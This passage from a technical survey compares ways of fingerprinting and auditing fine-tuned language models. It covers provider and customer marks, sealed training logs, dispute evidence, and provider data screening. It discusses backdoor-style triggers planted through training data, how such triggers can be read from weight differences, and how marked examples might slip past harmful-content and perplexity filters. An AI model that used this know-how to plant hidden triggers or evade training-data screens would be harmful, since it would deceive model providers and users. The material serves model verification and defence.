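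*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) requires the provider to seal its training log before the auditor chooses which steps to repeat. The prototype caught false reports and skipped steps. Focusing on steps with unusual measurements cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests, but took 38% longer than random checking when skipped steps looked normal. Here the auditor sees the model and the data.

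In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model came from a declared dataset and training program. They consider this feasible for adapters, but Jin and colleagues say such proofs require too much computation to be practical. All these audits check more than vTune does, but they need the provider's cooperation, whereas a customer can use vTune without it.

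### When both sides mark the same copy

No published study appears to have tested a provider's mark and a customer's mark in the same copy of a model. In the closest test, by Li and colleagues, several marks from one owner didn't interfere with each other when first trained. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* describes how successive publishers of a model can each add their own fingerprint. The provider's and customer's marks can therefore probably coexist if their questions and answers differ enough.

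If the provider marks the finished adapter, it could weaken the customer's mark, because it is training an adapter on top of an adapter, the case in which Double-I weakened. A marking run is much shorter than the retraining in that test, so it should do less damage, but the provider wouldn't notice any damage it did. To detect it, the customer could include a few of its marked questions in the held-out examples that the provider uses to check quality. *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (2022) found that ownership marks also conflict with differentially private training, which adds noise to protect the training data.

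An audit could expose the provider's mark. A customer who repeats the agreed training steps will find that a copy marked after training doesn't match the sealed record. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) proposes proofs that a model differs from its base only in permitted ways, for example by an adapter of rank 8. A provider that added a second adapter to carry the mark would fail that check. A provider that marks its models should therefore say so to customers who want audits, without revealing the keys.

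If a third party is running the copy, the two marks provide complementary evidence. The provider's mark points to the training job, and the customer's shows that the suspect model learned from the customer's data, either directly or through the copy. Ownership of the model depends on the contract, not on either mark. Gloaguen and colleagues note that an ownership claim would usually also need training records, computing logs or even electricity bills.

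A customer's mark is weaker evidence in a dispute with the provider, because the provider has the training file. A dishonest provider could find the marked examples and train another model on them to make the customer look responsible for a leak. The weights may also reveal the mark. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that someone with a fine-tuned model and its base model can often read part of a hidden trigger from the difference between their weights. A customer who has an exported fine-tuned copy of a public model could try the same method on the provider's mark.

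The combination of marks could still help to locate a leak. If the provider always adds its mark last, a leaked copy with only the customer's mark may have come from the provider's own systems before the marking step. It may also be a delivered copy from which someone has erased the provider's mark, so this is a lead and not proof. The customer should deposit a dated, sealed record of its marked examples before uploading them.

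### Whether a provider would reject the examples

Providers screen training data mainly for harmful content. According to *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), they run classifiers on the dataset and reject it if the classifiers flag too much of the content. Questions about fruit or recipes shouldn't trigger such a filter, and OpenAI's service accepted vTune's examples in 2024.

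A perplexity filter would probably miss Double-I's examples in the training file, as it would miss the test questions. If a provider removes meaningless letters, the customer can use a real word as the secret, which worked just as well in Double-I's experiments.

A provider that screened for hidden triggers would have good reason to reject both kinds of mark, because a customer could plant a harmful behaviour in the same way. No study has measured how often such a screen would catch them. A customer who uses Double-I mainly to guard against outside thieves could declare its examples and ask the provider to accept them. A vTune customer can't do that, because a dishonest provider would then know exactly which examples to train on.
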